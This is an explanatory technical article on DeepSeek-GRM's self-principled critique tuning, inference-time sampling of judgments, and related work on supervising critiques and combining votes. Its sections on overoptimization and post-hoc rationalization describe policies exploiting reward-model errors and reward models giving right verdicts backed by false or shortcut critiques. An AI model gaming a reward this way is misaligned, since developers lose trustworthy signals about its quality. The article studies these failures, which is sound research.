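# Inference-time scaling of generalist generative reward models through sampled principles and critiques

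## Generative reward models and reward overoptimization

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human or ground-truth judgment. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. Many reward models output only a number, but a generative reward model (GRM) writes its judgment as text, and a short program extracts the score. Because the text can differ each time, a developer can sample many judgments of the same answers and combine them, using more computation at inference time, when the model is in use, in the hope of a more accurate score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, presents such a model, DeepSeek-GRM, and reports higher accuracy with up to 32 samples per query.

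Those accuracy figures come from fixed test sets. Training is a harder test of a reward model, because the language model being trained shifts towards outputs that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

### Why open-ended tasks need a learned reward

For some tasks, a program can check the response by comparing a mathematics answer with an answer key or running code against tests. No answer key exists for one of the queries that Liu and colleagues include, in which a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with explanations in analogies or metaphors, and two good reviews may hardly share a sentence. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that safety, politeness, tone and creativity are hard to express as one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers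 than to write an ideal one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds on such comparisons. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. The reward model then learns a score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, fitted so that differences in score predict the annotators' marks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that annotators prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

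$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will win half of their comparisons. An answer that scores one point higher than the other is predicted to win about 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

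### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative reward models

Developers usually build a scalar reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a "head" that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Liu and colleagues trained one as a baseline and used it to score two answers to the neuroscience query. It gave the first 0.4665 and the second 0.3209, although the second is labeled as the better answer.

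DeepSeek-GRM, which is built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model, was given the same pair of reviews. Before judging them, it stated four weighted criteria, called principles: depth of the analogies (30 per cent), coverage of the core material (30), clarity (20) and appeal (20). It then wrote a critique assessing both reviews against these principles, rated the second review's metaphors as deeper and more creative, and gave the reviews scores of 8 and 9. Liu and colleagues chose this case to show their model at its best, so it cannot be used to estimate how often either model errs.

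The semi-scalar reward model falls between these types. It writes a critique and then passes it to a numerical head for the score. Models of all these types can also differ in whether they use pointwise scoring, which gives each answer its own score, or pairwise scoring, which only picks the better of two. In the table below, the first and last rows show the real outputs for the two reviews, and the other rows describe the form an output would take.

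| Reward model | Scoring | Output for the two reviews | Scores a lone answer? | Changes when run again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | 0.4665 and 0.3209 | Yes | No |
| Scalar | Pairwise | One number, whose sign picks the winner | No | No |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | A critique and a number for each review | Yes | The text does, the number barely |
| Generative | Pairwise | A written comparison that names the better review | No | Yes |
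| Generative | Pointwise | Principles, a critique, then 8 and 9 | Yes | Yes |

The property in the last column determines whether resampling can help. A scalar model has fixed weights and no random steps, so it computes the same internal representation of a prompt and answer each time and multiplies it by the same head. Running it 32 times on the first review would give 0.4665 every time, so averaging the runs would not change the score.

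A generative model writes its judgment one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A different draw early on can lead to a different principle, which leads to a different critique and different scores. The amount of variation depends on the sampling temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated judgments of the same input are identical. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for their sampling experiments.

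The paper gives one example of the variation, a small programming task with two candidate solutions, of which only the second is correct. In the first sample, the critique marked both programs as faulty and gave each an 8. The correct program scored 9 to the other's 5 in the second sample, and 10 to 7 in the third. The correct program wins 27 to 20 when the three judgments are summed, but ties on the first judgment alone.

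Liu and colleagues trace the use of written principles to Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, people write a set of principles, the "constitution", and a language model uses it to criticize answers in place of human critics. Liu and colleagues object that a list written in advance is narrow, possibly biased and inflexible. For instance, the principle about the cases n = 0 and n = 1 in the programming example would be useless for judging a neuroscience review. DeepSeek-GRM therefore writes new principles for each query.

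### What the benchmarks measure

Liu and colleagues tested their model on four public benchmarks. Reward Bench contains chat, reasoning and safety queries, each with two answers, and its score is the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the answer labelled as better above the other. PPE also uses pairs, with one part made up of crowdsourced human preferences and the other of answers to tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics, science questions and code. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the pairs in either benchmark.

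The RMB benchmark covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of its items are pairs of answers, and others are longer lists, where a reward model is marked correct only if it identifies the single best answer. The usual procedure compares the best answer with each of the others in turn, and the reward model must prefer the best answer every time. Liu and colleagues instead showed DeepSeek-GRM the whole list at once. They describe this as harder, but it changed the model's results by half a point or less.

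In ReaLMistake, each query has one answer, and the task is to detect whether that answer contains an error. The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn error-free answer scores higher than a randomly drawn faulty one. Random guessing yields 50 per cent.

The "overall" score in the DeepSeek paper is the unweighted average of the scores on Reward Bench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, so PPE has half the weight. ReaLMistake is not included.

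Reward Bench, PPE and RMB measure static accuracy, which is how often the reward model picks the answer labelled as better in a fixed test set. This accuracy depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user complains that some cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In one answer, the assistant admits to having no live data and explains where to look prices up. The other answer gives a table of "updated" prices and is labelled as better. DeepSeek-GRM scored the candid answer higher, 7 against 5, which counts as an error under that label. More importantly, the answers in a test set don't change in response to the scores they receive.

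### Optimizing against a reward

The policy is the language model that developers train with the reward model's scores or select answers from. The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network next to the policy, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in their experiments, and the reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for answer $i$ from its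 reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of the answer receives this advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a cap on the strength of any one update.

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. If those small gaps are noise in the reward model, the policy trains on noise. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Ties are likely when a reward model gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, as DeepSeek-GRM does by default, which is one practical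 reason to want finer scores.

Both methods move the distribution of answers away from where it started. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become than it was under the initial policy. It is zero for an unchanged policy and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They also commonly subtract a multiple of it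 from the training objective, which keeps the policy near a reference model and, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, makes it less likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Developers optimize a proxy reward and check the result against a gold reward, a reference they trust more. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

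Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure reward overoptimization in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

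The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A lower β therefore means a later and higher peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, so a larger one helped by lowering β.

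Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Some of their other findings limit how widely the curve applies. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL divergence can only be used to compare runs of the same method. A KL penalty only made the run stop earlier, without improving the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though the authors suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. The gold reward also came from a model, and no humans checked the final answers.

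Gao and colleagues also consider a case directly relevant to sampled judgments, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Optimizing the proxy then partly selects for favorable noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since the measured gold reward did fall, they conclude that either the noise was of another kind or something other than noise was involved.

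Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

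Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of gold rewards among answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimization has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward followed the square root of $\log M$ closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Either way the returns are slow: a 500-fold increase in data raises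 the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40 per cent.

Sampling more judgments from a reward model does not increase $M$, so under this theory it could bring a proxy closer to the limit set by its data but could not raise that limit. However, the theory leaves out what a large language model learns in pretraining, which may matter a good deal for a reward model that reasons in text.

Liu and colleagues leave the use of their model in reinforcement learning to future work, so their benchmark results do not show whether the accuracy gained by sampling more judgments survives when a policy is optimized against the combined score. The method's value for training depends on whether it does. One view is that sampling improves the reward, since more judgments apply more principles and the combined score comes closer to real quality. Another is that sampling removes only random error and leaves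 shared errors, which recur in most samples from one reward model, for the policy to exploit. A third view is that static accuracy is the wrong measure, because a reward model can pick the right answer in fixed pairs more often and still be no better to train on.

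## How self-principled critique tuning trains the reward model

Sampling more judgments helps only if the judgments differ in useful ways, and Liu and colleagues argue that training can make them do so. Their method, self-principled critique tuning (SPCT), teaches a reward model to write principles that suit the query and critiques that apply those principles. Much of the argument that more inference compute can produce better rewards depends on this training.

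### From supplied principles to generated ones

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles improve judgments. In each of four attempts per test item, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers, and the researchers kept the principles that led to scores matching the label. They then had GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B, the Google model underlying DeepSeek-GRM, judge the answers with no principles, with their own principles, and with the filtered principles from GPT-4o. The test items came from Chat Hard, which contains the difficult conversations in Reward Bench, and from IFEval, the part of PPE that tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

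| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles but improved by 1.7 points on Chat Hard with the filtered ones. Gemma, a much weaker judge on Chat Hard, gained 4.9 points there from its own principles and 8.9 from the filtered ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that the right principles help, but that models do not reliably write them unaided.

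The filtered rows probably overstate how much the principles help. The filter used the labels of the same items the judges were then tested on, so it favoured any principle that happened to point to the labelled answer. A principle that rewards brevity would pass whenever the better answer was also the shorter one, whether or not brevity mattered to the query. The effect for GPT-4o is also small, since 1.7 points on Chat Hard is about eight of its 456 pairs.

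No such filter is available when a reward model is in use, because nobody knows the right verdict yet. The alternative is to train the model to write principles that would have passed. For this, Liu and colleagues moved the principles from the model's input to its output. Given a query $x$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the model first samples principles $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and then a critique $C$ that depends on them:

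$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\big).$$

The critique ends in the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The functions $p_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ are the same network, with weights $\theta$, which writes the principles and the critique in one pass. Because the model generates the tokens of both, training on the final scores can change the principles as well as the critique.

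### Rejective fine-tuning

SPCT has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the output format by having it imitate selected judgments. DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model with 236 billion parameters, wrote three candidate judgments for each query, which had one or more answers. The queries and answers came from sources that included public preference collections, the MATH training set of competition problems, and DeepSeek's internal data.

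Liu and colleagues discarded every judgment with a wrong verdict. When a query had two or more answers, a verdict counted as correct if the answer labelled best scored strictly higher than each of the others. When it had one answer, the score had to equal the label. They also dropped queries for which all three judgments were correct, because they were too easy to teach the model anything.

For some hard queries, all three judgments were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore also used hinted sampling, in which DeepSeek-V2.5 is told which answer is best and then writes one judgment. This yields training examples for hard queries, but the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, arriving at the known winner without working through the problem. A model that imitates these shortcuts learns to write critiques that do not support their scores.

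Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-2-27B on the 186,000 selected judgments combined with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage the model learns from its own judgments. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with the reward model in the policy's place: its judgments form the group, and a fixed rule scores them. If $j$ is the labelled best answer, the rule is

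$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } n \ge 2 \text{ and } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \ne j, \\ +1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } S_1 \text{ equals the label}, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model wrote four judgments per query. If three are right and one is wrong, the mean reward is 0.5, the right judgments each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes the principles and critiques of the three right judgments more probable. Groups with four equal rewards provide no training signal, so Liu and colleagues limited their number by removing queries that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, had judged correctly in all three attempts. That left 237,000 queries.

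Unlike DeepSeek's earlier work on reasoning models, this stage had no separate reward for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues instead used a stronger KL penalty to preserve the format and prevent biases. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the model tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat section of Reward Bench and the harmlessness section of RMB, while favouring other domains. Since 0.08 was the largest value they tried, a still stronger penalty might have worked better.

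The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100 processors, or about 4,450 processor-hours. For models larger than 27 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues lacked the resources for the second stage and ran only the first, with 50,000 selected judgments.

### What each part of the training contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time and measured average static accuracy, with one judgment per item at temperature zero.

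| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SPCT | 69.9 |
| Full SPCT without principles | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the selected judgments | 68.7 |
| Rejective fine-tuning only | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning without hinted judgments | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning without unhinted judgments | 67.4 |
| Fine-tuning without any selected judgments | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning without general instruction data | 63.3 |

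Removing the principles lowered the score by 2.4 points, more than skipping reinforcement learning did. The gap was similar when Liu and colleagues summed eight sampled judgments, with scores of 70.6 with principles and 68.0 without. A second experiment suggests that the content of the principles matters, and not just the extra text the model writes before it commits to a score. When GPT-4o judged with principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written, it reached 78.1 per cent on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, compared with 75.9 and 55.6 with its own principles, although both sets put extra text before the verdict. Part of that content may be a hint, however, because DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles, and its choice of principles can reveal which answer it is inclined to prefer.

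Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score by 1.1 points. It raised the score of a model trained only on general instruction data by 2.6 points, from 66.1 to 68.7, which is close to the score from imitating the larger model's judgments. Within Reward Bench, the gain was concentrated in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 79.2 to 83.8 per cent and the judgments also grew longest. Accuracy on the easier chat pairs fell slightly, from 94.7 to 94.1 per cent.

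Removing the hinted judgments lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the unhinted ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that hinted judgments helped less because of the shortcuts. Removing the general instruction data lowered the score more than removing either kind of judgment, which suggests that much of a generative reward model's accuracy comes from ordinary language-model ability.

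Training data from one domain also affected accuracy in others. Removing the MATH examples lowered Reward Bench accuracy from 86.0 to 83.0 per cent, mostly because Chat Hard fell from 78.3 to 70.4, while accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs rose by two points. Liu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model generalizes beyond its training domains. The results also mean that changing one part of the data can shift judgments in an apparently unrelated area, in a direction that is hard to predict.

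One baseline helps isolate the effect of pointwise scores. It is a pairwise judge with the same base model and two training stages as DeepSeek-GRM. It also writes criteria and a critique, but then only names the better answer. It averaged 67.8 per cent, 2.1 points below DeepSeek-GRM. The scoring format was not the only difference, though, because the pairwise judge's reinforcement learning could use only paired data.

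These gains are modest, but they support the claim that training matters for a generative reward model and that the principles contribute to its performance.

### What the objective leaves free

The reward rule checks only whether the labelled best answer scored highest, but training a policy on the scores uses much more information than that. Suppose a policy generates four answers and the reward model scores them together. The table below shows four invented sets of scores, each listed from the truly best answer to the truly worst, with the reward each set would receive in SPCT and the advantages GRPO would compute from it for the policy.

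| Scores, best to worst answer | Reward in SPCT | Advantages for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 2, 1 | +1 | +1.13, +0.85, −0.85, −1.13 |
| 9, 3, 2, 1 | +1 | +1.69, −0.24, −0.56, −0.88 |
| 9, 3, 5, 7 | +1 | +1.34, −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 |
| 8, 9, 2, 1 | −1 | +0.85, +1.13, −0.85, −1.13 |

The first two rows rank the answers identically, but because their margins differ, one reinforces the second-best answer and the other suppresses it. The third row trains the policy to write more answers like the worst one, yet SPCT still rewards the judgment. The last row swaps the top two answers and would give the policy nearly the same update as the first row, but SPCT penalizes it as heavily as a complete reversal of the ranking.

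SPCT gives scores of 6 and 5 the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, so its objective neither encourages nor checks for sensible margins between scores. The margins may still be sensible, because the prompt describes what the numbers from 1 to 10 mean and the base model can already use such scales to some extent. Margins have a clearer basis in scalar reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, where they represent probabilities of preference.

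A second gap is in scoring single answers. Liu and colleagues had labels for single answers only on verifiable questions, where an answer is correct or incorrect, and they trained on these with a separate prompt under which the model gives a score of 0 or 1. SPCT therefore never trained the model to score a single answer from 1 to 10, or to judge a single answer to an open-ended query at all. Some of the skill transfers, since on ReaLMistake, where the model scored single answers from 1 to 10, DeepSeek-GRM reached a ROC-AUC of 72.2 per cent, compared with 65.8 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B and 69.3 for the scalar baseline. But ReaLMistake tests error detection, which is close to the verifiable questions in the training data, so it gives little indication of how well the model would grade a single poem or piece of advice.

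The third gap is that a judgment with a false critique still receives +1 if its verdict is right. The update then makes the whole text more probable, including the false parts. In the cryptocurrency example, DeepSeek-GRM's critique called the table of "updated" prices accurate, though the model could not check them. It preferred the candid answer for other reasons. If the model had chosen the table for its supposed accuracy, its verdict would have matched the label, and the rule would have rewarded it in training.

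Lucky verdicts are common when there are only two answers to choose from. A judge that flipped a coin three times for each pair would be right every time on one pair in eight and wrong every time on another one in eight. On the remaining three quarters, the filter in rejective fine-tuning would find at least one judgment to accept. On hard tasks the model may be close to guessing. DeepSeek-GRM scores 59.8 per cent on the checkable half of PPE. If it could identify the better answer in some pairs and chose at random in the rest, it would have identified about 20 per cent and been lucky on another 40, so two thirds of its correct verdicts would be luck. Real judgments do not divide so neatly, but another result also suggests that the model often guesses. Its accuracy on these pairs rose to 91.6 per cent when the prompt included the reference solution, so it can compare answers with a solution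 but often lacks one.

Liu and colleagues examined ten failures from each benchmark by hand. They found that the principles were mostly sound and that the errors were usually in the critiques, because the task was too complex or required expert knowledge. They looked only at wrong verdicts, so they could not tell how often a right verdict rests on a wrong critique. They also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that rates sampled judgments so that only the scores from the best-rated ones are summed. It does not solve this problem either, because it learned to recognize judgments that pass the same rule.

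### Supervising the critique

Two later projects measured this problem and changed the training objective to address it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied models that write a list of principles, state for each one whether answer A or B is better or the two are tied, and then name an overall winner. They worry about post-hoc rationalization, in which the model picks a winner from superficial cues such as length or style, then fills in the individual verdicts to match.

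They tested for it on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which professional annotators explain their preferences in writing. A language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the annotators' comments into reference evaluations and compared the reward models' output with them. In the table below, "process consistency" measures how well a model's principles match the annotators', and "local accuracy" is the share of its verdicts on the matching principles that are correct.

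| Training | Final verdict (%) | Process consistency (%) | Local accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then GRPO on the final verdict | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then GRPO with supervised critiques (STEP-GRM) | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Reinforcement learning on the final verdict alone improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse. STEP-GRM, the researchers' own method, adds two training signals and improved both the verdicts and the reasons.

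The first is a "probe", a separate 4-billion-parameter model that sees the query, both answers and a single principle, and decides which answer that principle favours. It does not see the other principles or the overall winner, so it cannot adjust its decision to fit them. The reward for a judgment is then

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{crit}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the right winner and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{crit}}$ is the share of individual verdicts on which the probe agrees, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct formatting. Suppose a model picks A, which is right, and claims that all four of its principles favour A. If the probe agrees on only two of them, $R_{\text{crit}}$ is 0.5, and the model would have earned more by admitting that the other two were ties or favoured B. Chen and colleagues froze the probe during this stage so that the two models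 could not drift towards each other.

The second signal is meant to improve the model's choice of principles. During training, the model computes two probabilities for each token it has written, one with the normal prompt and one with a high-quality reference list of principles added. An additional training term gives a large weight to tokens that the list makes more likely and a small weight to the others. The weight is 0.97 for a token whose probability doubles and 0.03 for one whose probability halves. In effect, the model learns to write as though the list were in its prompt.

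A much larger Qwen model annotated about 109,000 preference pairs, of which 20,000 were used for fine-tuning, 10,000 for the probe and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Without the probe's reward, local accuracy was only 56.45 per cent, so most of the improvement in individual verdicts comes from the probe. During training without this reward, the reward for final verdicts kept rising while agreement with the probe fell sharply.

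It is unknown how much DeepSeek-GRM suffers from the same drift. Its objective has the same blind spot, but Chen and colleagues trained much smaller models (4 and 8 billion parameters) to choose a winner instead of giving scores, and they used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. SPCT's strong KL penalty may have kept DeepSeek-GRM's critiques closer to those it learned in fine-tuning. The reference evaluations also passed through a language model, which adds its own error.

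Better critiques brought a smaller improvement in static accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3 per cent with outcome-only training and 79.7 per cent with STEP-GRM across Reward Bench and RM-Bench, the latter designed to detect judges that style can sway. A test that scores only verdicts can evidently miss most of a reward model's faulty reasoning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from the same weakness, that a choice between two answers is too easy to get right by chance, and take their supervision from human critiques. These are expensive, so only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs have one. From these they train a "MetaCritic" with two parts. A generator reads the query and answers and lists the keypoints that a sound critique should cover. A verifier then checks the reward model's critique and marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect.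 With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the quality of the critique is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that matches three keypoints out of five scores 0.75 if it omits the other two and 0.6 if it gets them wrong, so getting keypoints wrong lowers the score more than omitting them. A judgment that picks the right winner receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critique's score $q$. A judgment that picks the wrong winner gets 0 however good its critique is, and one with an invalid format gets −1. Li and colleagues give no reward for critiques that come with wrong verdicts because a model could otherwise collect reward for plausible critiques while its verdicts got worse.

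Their method also uses groups in which every judgment is wrong. The model revises one of the failed judgments with the keypoints and the verifier's marks in its prompt, but not the label. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed judgment, so the model can learn from the group. This help is more careful than the hints in SPCT, which reveal the winner.

On seven benchmarks, EnGRICH averaged 69.2 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 70.3 per cent with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training the same models with GRPO on verdicts alone gave 65.9 and 67.4 per cent. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. Even with the critique reward, 17 per cent of the Gemma model's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique. The share rose to 26 per cent when they removed that reward.

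The quality of the supervision depends on the model that provides it. When Li and colleagues froze the keypoint generator after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7 per cent, slightly below the result with no critique supervision. The probe and the MetaCritic are also learned proxies, and a reward model can learn their mistakes just as a policy can learn a reward model's mistakes.

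Both teams also trained policies. Chen and colleagues used their reward models to label preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The policy trained on labels from the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM averaged 48.8 per cent on two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 per cent for policies trained with the best competing reward models. They did not include a policy trained with the outcome-only version of their own model, so the difference may have causes other than the supervised critiques.

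Li and colleagues did make that comparison, by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps of GRPO against each version of the Gemma reward model. The outcome-only version raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 15.2 to 19.2 per cent, but lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 84.8 to 83.7. EnGRICH raised the two scores to 21.4 and 87.1. The IFEval result is stronger evidence because programs can check whether an answer follows its instructions, whereas GPT-5.5 judged the Arena-Hard answers. But EnGRICH was also the more accurate reward model on fixed pairs, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of sounder critiques from that of more accurate verdicts.

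## Other reward models that sample and combine judgments

Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 judgments from DeepSeek-GRM and add up the scores for each answer. Other research groups have also sampled several judgments from one reward model and combined them, using different base models, training data and combining rules. This usually raised static accuracy. Majority voting typically added one to three points, and averaging scores added more, mainly because single scores often tie. Some of these models judge every answer under the same fixed instructions, so the gain does not depend on sampling new principles, which DeepSeek-GRM does.

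### How the combining rule changes the result

Suppose a generative reward model scores three answers three times, with these invented results.

| Judgment | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum | 20 | 22 | 20 |

Summing or averaging the scores makes B the best answer, but a majority vote between A and B picks A, which scores higher in two of the three judgments. The vote ignores the margins, which are one point each time A wins and four points when B wins. If the second judgment reflects a real error in A, averaging rightly gives it more weight. If not, voting limits the effect of the bad judgment, which counts only once however extreme its scores are.

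A knockout tournament compares two answers at a time and drops the loser. Under majority voting, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the winner is whichever answer sits out the first round. A round robin, which compares every pair, would give each answer one win. Summed scores cannot produce such a cycle because they place all the answers on one scale.

A mean keeps more information than a vote, but SPCT does not train the margins, so whether averaging helps has to be tested.

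### Majority votes over new reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents RRM, a judge that reasons at length before choosing the better of two answers. Its developers started from Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and applied GRPO with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Every judgment uses the same prompt, which lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, so repeated samples differ only in their reasoning.

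A majority vote over 16 samples raised accuracy on Reward Bench from 82.2 to 84.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 91.2 to 91.9 per cent for the larger one. The smaller model gained 4.4 points on ordinary chat and 3.8 on reasoning, but only 1.1 on Chat Hard and 0.6 on safety. Judges trained on the same data to answer without reasoning scored 80.2 per cent for the smaller model and 90.4 per cent for the larger one. Voting therefore improved the smaller model's accuracy slightly more than reasoning did, but it required 16 times as many judgments.

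In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, again with GRPO. In most pairs, the worse answer was a language model's response to a distorted version of the user's request. Compared with a single judgment at temperature zero, a majority vote over 32 samples raised accuracy on PPE from 59.8 to 61.3 per cent for the smaller model and from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 2.7 points on tasks with checkable results but by only 0.3 points on human preferences.

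Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. On PPE's checkable tasks, swapping the two answers changed the verdict of a single judgment in 36.8 per cent of pairs for the smaller J1 model and 21.9 per cent for the larger one. Reversals became less common with more samples, so at least some were random.

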